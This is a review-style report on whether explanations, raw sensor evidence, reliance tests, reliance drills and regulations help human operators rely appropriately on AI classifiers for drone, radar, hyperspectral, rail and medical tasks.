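*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, tested explanations of numerical data. It studied software that detects cyberattacks on drones from the drones' network traffic and movements. The software classified 81% of its test data correctly.

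Fifty-seven people reviewed 20 of the software's verdicts after the event. The researchers chose 14 right verdicts and six wrong ones. They included wrong verdicts with high confidence and right ones with low confidence, so that participants couldn't rely on the software's confidence to tell which were right. Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but not with drones.

The researchers divided the participants evenly into three groups. The control group saw the verdicts without explanations. The dashboard group could also open four tools:

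- charts of how each measurement generally affects the probability of an attack
- a list of how much each measurement contributed to this verdict, the numerical counterpart of an attribution map
- the smallest changes to the data that would have produced a different verdict
- a simulator for trying out other values.

The conversational group could get the same information through a chatbot. A language model, Llama 3.1, interpreted each question, ran the appropriate tool and summarised the result in prose.

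Participants made one decision before using their interface and another afterwards, which let Nguyen and colleagues calculate two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often participants corrected a mistake by following correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they kept a correct judgement despite wrong advice.

| | Control | Dashboard | Conversational |
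|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The control group was less accurate than the software alone, which was right on 14 of its 20 verdicts, or 70%. Both explanations raised people's overall accuracy, but only to about the level they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

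If each decision was simply whether to accept the verdict, the averages also show how each group handled right and wrong verdicts. The control group accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts, and both groups with explanations accepted about 13. The control and dashboard groups each rejected about 1.8 of the six wrong verdicts, and the conversational group rejected about 1.2. All of the improvement therefore came from accepting more right verdicts, and chatbot users appear to have caught fewer errors than people with no explanation.

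The results were worse for relative self-reliance, which measures how often people who had correctly disagreed with a wrong verdict kept their judgement. The conversational group averaged only 11%. The dashboard group also scored far below the control group, even though these two groups ended up rejecting about the same number of wrong verdicts. Individual scores are erratic because each person had at most six chances to keep a correct judgement, and probably often fewer.

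Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the three groups differed overall, but not whether the chatbot differed from the dashboard. Some of their test statistics also look too large for 57 people with such widely scattered scores. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the statistic for relative AI reliance should be about 1.4, not the reported 11.0, and the one for relative self-reliance should be about 10, not 38.3. The analysis may have treated several scores from each person as scores from different people. With the corrected statistics, the difference in self-reliance would still be significant, but the improvement in AI reliance would not.

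Participants rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90) but reported almost the same understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the verdicts easier to accept, while the dashboard's raw data encouraged people to check. This fits the results, although the ratings don't measure how much anyone checked. Nguyen and colleagues also propose making operators compare the chatbot's claim with a chart before confirming a decision, but the experiment did not test this.

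### Developers may have more use for explanations than operators

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested the wrong users. A hurried operator has to act on one image and one map. A developer can examine maps for hundreds of images, notice that many of them highlight the ground and change the training data. Li and colleagues similarly measured the contribution of clutter, altered its brightness and measured again. Bauer and colleagues summarised the maps of 400 images and found that one network used the vehicle more, relative to its shadow, than another did, which no single map could have shown. An auditor deciding whether a system is fit for use in a new region needs the same sort of evidence.

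In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence contractor Raytheon argue that domain experts without technical knowledge of AI prefer explanations that use familiar concepts to ones that highlight pixels. For an analyst checking aircraft that software has found in satellite images, these concepts might be the number of engines or the type of wing. She can check in the image whether an aircraft has two engines, but a highlighted patch on the fuselage leaves her guessing what the network found there. However, some of these methods need people to choose and label the concepts in advance, and they may choose the wrong ones. People may also like such explanations without making better decisions, as with the drone chatbot.

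The case for giving attribution maps to developers is stronger, but developers also have other tools. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods relied on background clutter in the MSTAR images, years before researchers made attribution maps of deep networks on the same images. Developers can detect this problem without a map by blanking out the vehicle and measuring the remaining accuracy, and Shaya recommends publishing that result beside every accuracy figure. Maps can then help developers find which images and regions are responsible.

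The claim that trained users benefit has less support. Everyone in the drone experiment had experience with AI, and they still accepted most of the wrong verdicts, but general experience differs from practice in reading explanations. A fairer test would teach analysts what a map looks like when a network is using the background, then measure how many planted errors they catch in new terrain and how many correct results they reject. Until such training is shown to work, a developer who finds that a network depends on the ground could warn operators that its results are unreliable in terrain unlike the sites it was trained on, since they can apply that warning without interpreting a map.

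## Does giving people the sensor evidence help them check the system?

A designer can give operators the sensor data to check a classifier's result themselves, instead of explaining the classifier. For example, the display can show the spectrum of a doubtful pixel beside the spectra of the materials it might be. This gives operators evidence about what is on the ground, which they can use without knowing how the software works. An attribution map, by contrast, shows what affected the classifier's score.

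Sensor evidence helps people check the system only if they have a reason to check and the data can reveal the error. In the most similar experiments, students who could see the raw data behind a weather forecast trusted the forecast more but did not make better decisions.

### People check when the check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable weakness of human thinking. People who receive an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. They weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, often unconsciously. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier explanations failed to do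 this. In one experiment, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage it was meant to explain.

Suppose an analyst needs 60 seconds to classify an object from the raw data, and her software is wrong about one object in ten. If she considers a wrong report as bad as losing five minutes, accepting every result is as bad as losing an average of 30 seconds per object. If an explanation takes 50 seconds to check, she will do better to accept the result unchecked, even though checking is quicker than classifying the object herself. If a display cuts the check to ten seconds, she should check every object.

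The check therefore has to take less time than it saves by preventing errors. This is harder to achieve when the software is accurate. If only one result in 100 is wrong, accepting everything loses her an average of three seconds per object, so even the ten-second check isn't worthwhile unless she considers errors much worse than this assumes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were easy, people over-relied on the AI equally with and without explanations. When the mazes were harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, and the reduction was larger if the explanations were easy to follow. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. However, mazes suit this argument unusually well because anyone can trace a route and see whether it reaches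 the exit, while people can rarely check a system's answer that conclusively by looking at a radar image.

Later research suggests that making checks easier isn't always enough. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a computer simulation of AI users. When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, the effort of checking was one of the main causes of over-reliance, but reducing that effort did not by itself reduce the harm. Making checks highly visible to other simulated users worked much better.

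Real people may also check a system's answers poorly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants searching for information with a chatbot used a fact-checking tool at least once, but over-reliance persisted. The type of evidence may also affect reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less over-reliance. A source gives the reader something outside the model to compare with its answer.

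### Morison and Woods's display shows how closely each material matches

In 2016, Morison and Woods designed a display to show analysts the comparisons their hyperspectral software discarded. It plots the spectral angles between pixels and reference materials.

Even 13 pixels and 15 references produce 195 angles, too many to read at once. The display therefore shows one reference against all the pixels, and one pixel against all the references:

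1. The screen has two quarter-circles side by side, which together form a half-circle. Squares on the left represent reference materials and squares on the right represent pixels. A square close to the vertical line in the middle is a good match, and one close to the horizontal is a poor match. Before the analyst selects anything, all the squares lie on the horizontal.
2. The analyst selects a reference on the left, such as a vehicle paint. Each pixel on the right moves to its angle from that paint, so the most similar pixels end up nearest the vertical.
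3. She selects one of these pixels. Each reference on the left moves to its angle from that pixel, and she can see how the pixel compares with every material in the library.

A line marks the detection threshold. When there is a clear match, the selected pixel and reference are above the line, near the vertical, and all the other squares are far below it. When there is no match, the selected pair is below the line and no other pixel is close to the reference. When there are several plausible matches, the selected pair is above the line, but other references are also near the vertical. A yes-or-no display would show the same detection for a clear match as for several plausible ones.

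The full version adds a mirror image underneath for background materials, which the analyst expects to find in the scene. A pixel that closely matches the paint in the top half but nothing in the bottom half is a strong detection. Morison and Woods also describe a harder case, in which one of two pixels matches the target better but also matches a background material, so the other pixel is more likely to be the target. The analyst would still need to select the other pixel and check whether it resembles a different background material.

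Morison and Woods built a prototype of the display and worked through these cases, but they did not report testing it with analysts, so it remains a design proposal. They expect its visual patterns to help analysts assess results quickly, but they report no measurements of speed or accuracy.

In practice, the scale could make close matches hard to tell apart. In the earlier example of paint and roofing, one pixel was 2.9° from the paint and 2.2° from the roofing. On a quarter-circle with a radius of 10 cm, the two references would be about 1 mm apart. Every match within a 6° threshold would fall within about 1 cm of an arc nearly 16 cm long. Morison and Woods say that other scales may suit other uses, and a real system would probably need to stretch the part near the vertical.

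The display also can't show more information than the angles contain. *An Extended Spectral Angle Map for Hyperspectral and Multispectral Imaging* (2011) notes that a single angle does not uniquely specify a spectrum. Its method added a measure of position to separate materials in a real image that the angle alone could not. The choice of reference spectra also matters. In *Assessing the Influence of Reference Spectra on Synthetic SAM Classification Results*, Hecker, van der Meijde and colleagues (2008) classified artificial images of three minerals using libraries from different sources, including airborne images and ground measurements, to measure how much the source affected the results.

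The display would also give no sign that a material was missing from the library or that the software had misjudged the atmosphere.

### Raw weather data raised trust but not accuracy

Short's (2026) master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, tested what happens when people can see the data behind a result. In two online experiments, students decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least six inches of snow fell. Short excluded participants who were right no more than half the time, leaving 202 of 208 in the first experiment and 161 of 163 in the second.

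Each student received ten forecasts from one fictitious weather service and ten from another. Following the forecasts led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group. One service gave only the predicted snowfall. The other added icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, coloured red if they pointed to heavier snow, and a map showing whether the wind would carry the storm to the school. After each decision, the students learned how much snow had fallen.

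The experiments differed in why the forecasts were wrong. In the first, the weather was simply hard to predict, so the raw data matched the forecast even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, the software had miscalculated, but the raw data matched the snowfall that followed, so a student who read them correctly could catch the error.

| Effect of adding raw data | Unpredictable weather | Miscalculated forecasts |
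|---|---|---|
| Trust in individual forecasts | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in the service at the end | No significant difference | Higher, mainly at 70% reliability |
| How often students followed the forecast | No significant difference | Less often |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No significant difference |

Greater reliability had more consistent benefits. In both experiments, students given forecasts that were 90% reliable reported more trust at the end, followed the forecasts more often and made more correct decisions than students given forecasts that were 70% reliable. But the 90% group would have been more accurate if they had followed every forecast. The 70% group followed their forecasts 82% to 85% of the time.

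The miscalculated forecasts are the better test of whether people can use sensor evidence to check a system. Students with the raw data trusted the service more but followed it less often, so trust ratings alone would have been a misleading measure of how they used it. They seem to have noticed that some forecasts conflicted with the data, but they didn't reject the miscalculated ones often enough to become more accurate.

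Short suggests that students did not interpret the data as intended, and several said they were confused. The amount of snow depended on how many of the four cues pointed to heavy snow, but nobody told the students this. If they had known that three or four such cues meant at least six inches, they could have checked a forecast in seconds by counting the cues.

The fall in accuracy when the weather was unpredictable may have another cause, because the forecasts shown with raw data differed from those shown without it. Students were especially reluctant to follow a forecast of exactly six inches. In the 90% group, a student who rejected all of those forecasts and accepted the rest, without looking at the raw data, would have been right on nine of the ten forecasts shown without raw data and seven of the ten shown with it. In the 70% group, she would have been right on eight of the ten without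 raw data and seven of the ten with it.

The second experiment used the same design, so this imbalance could also have hidden a benefit from the raw data. Students tended to be more accurate when they had raw data that could reveal errors, but the difference between the experiments was not significant (p = 0.07). A fairer test would first teach people how to read the data, then show them the same forecasts with and without it.

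In the two experiments, 78% and 84% of the students preferred the service that supplied the data, and more than half thought it was more accurate, although both services were equally reliable. *VArify* (2026) cites a similar problem among experts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. These experts could over-trust a language model's wrong answers if the answers came with helpful-looking visualisations. Seeing evidence can therefore reassure people who haven't checked it.

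### Rail experts wanted the history of an alarm as well as the readings

Richards, Golightly and Palacin (2024), in *Cognitive Principles for Remote Condition Monitoring Applied to a Rail Pantograph System*, designed screens that put the evidence beside the alarm. The screens are for monitoring overhead wires and pantographs, the arms on the roofs of electric trains that collect current from those wires. A worn or badly adjusted pantograph can damage the wire, which can then damage the pantographs of passing trains. The screens follow the four stages in which rail technicians handle an alarm, from noticing it to clearing it.

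The design uses data including the force between the pantograph and the wire over 25 seconds, the wire's sideways acceleration, the weather, and video that shows electrical arcing. An operator who doubts an alarm about contact force could check for arcing or high wind.

Richards and colleagues showed the screens to subject-matter experts and based design recommendations on their comments. For the screen where operators decide whether an alarm is genuine, the experts suggested adding the train's location, how often the alarm had occurred in that area, and any earlier repairs. They also wanted colours to show how far a reading was beyond its expected value, not only whether it was too high. The evaluation suggested that operators need different routes through the screens. If a train must stop immediately, the operator should reach that decision in as few clicks as possible, whereas a slowly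 developing fault leaves time to study trends.

Expert comments can show what is missing from a screen, but not whether the finished design would help operators reject more false alarms. Asking for an alarm's history still makes sense, because technicians in other control rooms already judge alarms by what they know about the location and equipment. They can read that history faster than they can interpret a graph of contact force.

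### Some evidence arrives too late or has too much in it

An analyst with 400 alerts and one hour has nine seconds for each. Morison and Woods call this a performance ceiling, because the software can produce more alerts as the sensors improve, but the available people can investigate only a few. A display that speeds up each check raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Their design would have to handle images of perhaps a million pixels, and the analyst would still have to decide which pixels to select.

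Sometimes the evidence isn't available when someone has to decide. If the link from an aircraft can't carry all the data, the readings behind an alert may stay on board until it lands. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that in many decision-support settings, independent checking is effectively impossible at the time of the decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position.

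The "raw" data an analyst sees may also have been processed by software, because people can't read radar, sonar or hyperspectral readings directly. The image used for checking may therefore already contain the error. If the error comes from a calibration step that the detector also uses, the image will match the detector's output, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons

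An operator has a better chance of catching such a fault with a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. For example, a hyperspectral camera may mistake roofing for vehicle paint, but a radar image of the same place could show that the object is the size of a barn. A second hyperspectral camera might repeat the mistake. Similarly, two reports based on the same radar image can look like two separate pieces of evidence.

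Suppose software raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are real. A second sensor confirms 90% of the real targets and, if its errors are independent of the first sensor's, 10% of the false alerts. Suppose instead that half of the false alerts have a cause that always fools both sensors, such as a decoy vehicle with a realistic shape and paint.

| | Independent errors | Half of the false alerts fool both |
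|---|---|---|
| Real targets confirmed | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False alerts confirmed | 8 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
| Share of confirmed alerts that are real | 69% | 29% |

A confirmation raises the chance that an alert is real from 20% to 69% if the sensors' errors are independent, but only to 29% with the shared cause. Designers therefore need to test both sensors together on known false alerts to find out which conditions make both sensors wrong.

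Earlier experiments give some indirect support for giving people independent evidence. Chan's participants, who could check an agent's recommendations against data it lacked, corrected most of its errors. Physicians who had only the X-ray that the AI had supposedly analysed were usually wrong when its advice was wrong. The tasks are too different to compare directly, and reading an X-ray may simply be harder.

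A designer with two sensors also has to decide whether the software should use both. Combining them will often make the software more accurate, but then neither sensor gives the operator an independent check on the result. Keeping the radar separate preserves that check, but the software will miss some targets that the combined data would have revealed. This is worthwhile only if the operator has time to look at the radar and knows how to read it.

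## How can an organisation test whether its operators rely on a system appropriately, and what do the rules require?

An organisation that gives its operators a second sensor, a confidence figure or a clearer display still has to check whether they rely on the system more appropriately. Asking them is the easiest method but the least informative, because their ratings cannot show whether they follow correct output and reject incorrect output. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected such ratings, most often of people's confidence in their decisions, their trust, their mental effort, or how useful or understandable they found the advice.

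Some measures of behaviour have the same defect. Eight of the experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Suppose two analysts must each accept or reject 100 verdicts from a piece of software, 80 of which are correct.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 4 | 16 |
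| Agreement with the software | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 68 |

Analyst B accepts four in five verdicts whether they are right or wrong, so she isn't telling them apart. But both analysts follow the software equally often, and both might honestly give it the same trust rating.

Overall accuracy, which 16 of the experiments reported, separates these two but can still hide how people treat wrong output. An organisation therefore needs to measure both acceptance rates. Thirteen of the experiments measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. A test of over-reliance alone would give a perfect score to an operator who ignores the software completely.

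### People can feel that they understand a system they can't predict

A similar objection applies to questionnaires about understanding, although a good one is useful alongside a test. The Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale has six statements, which people rate from 1 to 6. Two are about transparency (whether people could see what information the system collected), two about understandability (whether they could follow how that information led to the result) and two about predictability (whether they could foresee the result).

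Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (*Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, 2024) tested the scale on 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app and 230 users of the music service Spotify. The six answers agreed closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.93 and 0.91). Scores correlated with trust at 0.53 for the contact-tracing app and 0.30 for Spotify. People who felt they understood the system tended to trust it more, but differences in felt understanding accounted for only about 28% and 9% of the variation in trust.

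Consistent answers can still be wrong. Neither survey tested what people knew about the app or the music service, so neither could show whether people who scored high understood more.

An organisation that rewrites a published scale to suit its staff may end up measuring something else. The Spotify users also completed a plain-language version of the scale, whose statements all begin with "I". The two versions correlated at only 0.52, although scales this consistent could correlate at up to about 0.90 if they measured the same thing. The plain version also correlated more strongly with people's general liking for technology. Schrills and colleagues suggest that statements beginning with "I" may reflect people's views of themselves more than their views of the system.

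The developers recommend comparing SIPA scores with performance, which can expose a false sense of understanding. One experiment made this comparison for automated insulin delivery devices, which read a glucose sensor and calculate how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes needs. Schrills and Thomas Franke first published the experiment in 2023, and Schrills later included it in a dissertation, *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks* (2025). Eighty people with type 1 diabetes completed the experiment, and the analysis covered 70 of them.

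The participants watched a simulated device make more than 60 calculations. Some saw four of the factors behind each calculation, such as current glucose and recent activity. Others saw eight, including the glucose target, and the rest saw all twelve, including how far one unit of insulin would lower the person's glucose. All participants then had to predict the device's answers, even where those answers were wrong. Knowing about diabetes was not enough for this, because the device's model accounted for only about 38% of the variation in insulin needs in its test data.

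SIPA ratings fell as people watched more calculations, although the researchers had expected them to rise. The amount of information on the screen affected the ratings only after repeated viewing. The ratings correlated strongly with trust and with satisfaction with the explanations. However, Schrills reports that showing people a lot of information may lead to a mismatch between how well they feel they understand the system and how well they can predict it.

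This mismatch arises because a participant can recognise all twelve factors on the screen without knowing how much weight the software gives to each. Similarly, a naval operator may read that a contact is "suspect" because of its speed, heading and lack of fishing gear, and find all three reasons sensible, but not know whether the software would still call it suspect at 20 knots instead of 30. The decline in ratings may mean that participants gradually noticed such gaps in their understanding, though they may also have been getting tired. Either way, a questionnaire at the end of a short demonstration could overstate how well operators understand the system.

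Asking operators to predict the software's output is a better test of understanding, but a poorly designed version is also misleading. Suppose the software marks 20 of 100 objects. An operator who predicts "no mark" every time is right about 80 of them. An operator who recognises vehicles well will also predict the output correctly whenever the software is right, even if she knows nothing about how it works. The organisation should therefore score her predictions separately on the cases where the software errs. If she predicts 95% of its correct results but only 10% of its mistakes, she can recognise vehicles but does not understand how the software works.

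### A usable test separates right output from wrong output

An operator who can predict a system's mistakes may still follow them when she is tired or in a hurry, so the organisation also has to test her decisions. A workable test has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with known answers, including real errors by the current version of the software. For detection software, include targets it failed to mark as well as false alarms.
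2. Have each operator judge every case without the software's output.
3. Show her the output on the display she normally uses, and record her final decision.
4. Report the results separately for right and wrong output, and within the wrong output, separately for false alarms and misses.

The organisation can use steps 2 and 3 to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but those measures leave out cases in which the operator and the software initially agree. Another approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, keeps all eight combinations, since the operator's first judgement, the software's output and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Sensor work needs all eight. If an analyst and her software both overlook a vehicle under trees, a measure of reliance may ignore the case because they agreed, but the organisation has still missed the vehicle.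 If this happens often, it needs another sensor more than it needs better-calibrated analysts.

Only four of the 22 experiments showed people the advice straight away, as an analyst's screen often does. An organisation could test half of the cases in two steps and the other half on the normal display. For the second half, it would also need the same operators to judge similar cases without the software, to see what the output changed.

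A test with few wrong results gives only a rough estimate of how often an operator catches them. If she catches 15 of 30, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%, which is too wide a range to distinguish her from a colleague who catches 18. Pooling the answers of ten operators helps the organisation judge a display or a training course, but those 300 answers are less informative than 300 independent ones, because all ten operators may miss errors in the same few difficult images.

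A test that includes many errors may also make operators much more alert than they are at work, for example if three in ten results are wrong in the test but only one in a hundred at work. The organisation can recalculate overall accuracy for the real error rate, but it can't correct for the difference in alertness. To measure how carefully operators normally check results, it has to test them while they are working.

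### Reliance drills plant errors in daily work

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing whether users rely on a system appropriately by secretly adding mistakes to its output. A user who notices and rejects the mistake passes the drill, and one who follows it may be over-reliant. They modelled the drills on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

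The proposal defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. The planted mistake therefore has to be one the operator would normally catch. If a radar analyst can't tell a particular truck from a tank without help, labelling the truck "tank" tests her skill at reading the image rather than her reliance on the system. An organisation could check whether analysts would normally catch the mistake by giving the same image to other analysts without the label. If nine in ten identify the truck unaided but only five in ten do so when the label says "tank", the label has misled people.

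After choosing the mistakes, the organisation assesses the danger, runs the drill, checks whether it caused any harm and corrects over-reliance. In one of the paper's scenarios, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error, and the system blocks the doctor from sending it. In another, military operators watch for hostile activity with software that analyses satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance. Hunter and colleagues would allow these drills only in a separate training environment, because a false report during an operation could be fatal. Operators in training know that nothing is at stake, so the drills are safer there but less realistic.

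In sensor analysis, a planted miss is more dangerous than a planted false alarm, because planting a miss in live work would mean hiding a real alert from the operator. Inserting a recorded scene with a known target would avoid this, provided the system reveals the drill before anyone sends an aircraft or stops a train.

Drills can also do harm after they end. Staff may feel anxious if their employer might trick them at any moment. They may start rejecting good output or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people after each drill, letting them suspend drills in an emergency, and starting with a simple warning before anything stricter.

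One drill is poor evidence about one person. An operator who catches 80% of planted errors will fail one drill in five, while an operator who catches only 40% will pass two in five. At one planted error per thousand results, an operator who handles 200 alerts a shift would see one every five shifts, so it would take months to tell these two apart. Drills are better for finding out whether a whole team misses a certain kind of error. They also don't measure under-reliance, so the organisation should compare the results with how often the same people accept correct output.

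Nobody has yet shown that drills improve reliance. Hunter and colleagues describe a trial that could test this, in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. Some would work without AI, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice that included one or two planted errors, with feedback. The paper reports no results from such a trial. Even a good result may not apply to operators in a control room at night, because it would come from students answering multiple-choice questions.

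### Exploring failures can teach people to distrust everything

Operators can also look for a system's errors openly, as part of their training. For example, radar analysts could guess where their classifier will fail on old images of deserts, towns and forests, then run it and check. This gives them practice in predicting its mistakes, which they may be unable to do even if they feel they understand the system.

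In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not entirely prevent insufficient checking.

In a 2024 experiment by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, people "debugged" an AI system to learn its weaknesses. Raees and Papangelis list this among the interventions with a negative influence on appropriate reliance and classify it under "poor impression", which suggests that people who studied the system's faults came to think too little of it. The students who distrusted a reliable aid after watching it miss a soldier reacted similarly.

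The effect on right results can easily outweigh the effect on wrong ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 results are right, and that after training an operator rejects 70% of the wrong ones instead of 50%, but accepts only 85% of the right ones instead of 95%. She catches two more errors but rejects nine more right results. That would be bad for a railway that sends out a repair team for each alarm, but it might suit a navy for which one wrong identification could kill an aircrew.

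Trainers may be able to limit the damage by showing each failure beside similar cases that the system gets right, and by telling operators how common each kind of failure is. For example, an analyst who sees ten failures over towns should also learn that the software made those ten errors across 200 images. An organisation can check whether this works by repeating the same split test with new images.

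Other approaches did better in the review by Raees and Papangelis, who class second opinions and "cognitive forcing" (making people think about a case before accepting advice) as having a positive influence. An analyst with hundreds of alerts may not have time for either.

### European law requires systems that people can oversee

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances that could create risks.

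Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* that, under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must have access to its capabilities and limitations, be able to detect and deal with problems, avoid over-relying on it and be able to stop or change its operation. On over-reliance, the article itself requires only that the design enable these people to remain aware of the tendency. Oversight measures should match the risk and the context. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

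None of these articles sets a rate at which operators must catch errors, or requires a provider to measure how often operators catch them. A provider could argue that a clear warning about automation bias is enough, though the sonar experiment gives little reason to think that such a warning improves reliance. Hunter and colleagues see Article 14 as a legal incentive for reliance drills, and a regulator might well welcome evidence from them, but the article doesn't mention drills or any equivalent.

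Saghafian and colleagues also distinguish oversight from transparency. A person who oversees a system needs enough knowledge to notice a problem and enough power to act on it. That power may be of little use if it takes too long to exercise. One review they cite found that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over. A stop button would satisfy part of Article 14, but an operator who needs that long to understand the situation may press it too late.

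Whether the Act covers a sensor-analysis system depends on its use. In the text adopted in 2024, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs independent approval under certain EU laws. This group includes much of the software that analyses medical scans. A system can also be high-risk because of a listed use, such as remote biometric identification, some police and border work, or a safety function in road traffic or the electricity supply. Railway, marine and aviation equipment is mostly subject to its own EU legislation, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to much of the monitoring equipment on trains and ships.

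These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Defence and medical rules come closer to asking for evidence

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the radar analyst's software or the Patriot. If a company sells the same satellite-image software to a border agency, the exclusion doesn't apply to the agency's use.

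The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing, and training that helps operators understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions.

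This requirement goes further than disclosure because someone has to test the weapon in conditions like those it will be used in. Such a test could include friendly aircraft that the software classifies as missiles, and could record how many crews hold their fire. But the directive doesn't specify that measurement, so a weapon could perform well in its tests without anyone learning how its crew responds to a wrong classification. The directive also covers only weapons, which would not usually include an analyst's image software.

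In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on how well the clinician and the software perform together, instead of testing the software in isolation. In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA also recommends studying how clinicians perform with the device. These studies often compare clinicians using the device with clinicians reading unaided.

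These studies are the closest any of the rules come to evidence of appropriate reliance, because they measure people's decisions. But if a manufacturer reports only overall accuracy, a hospital that wants to know how its radiologists respond to wrong marks would have to ask for separate results on those cases or run the test itself.
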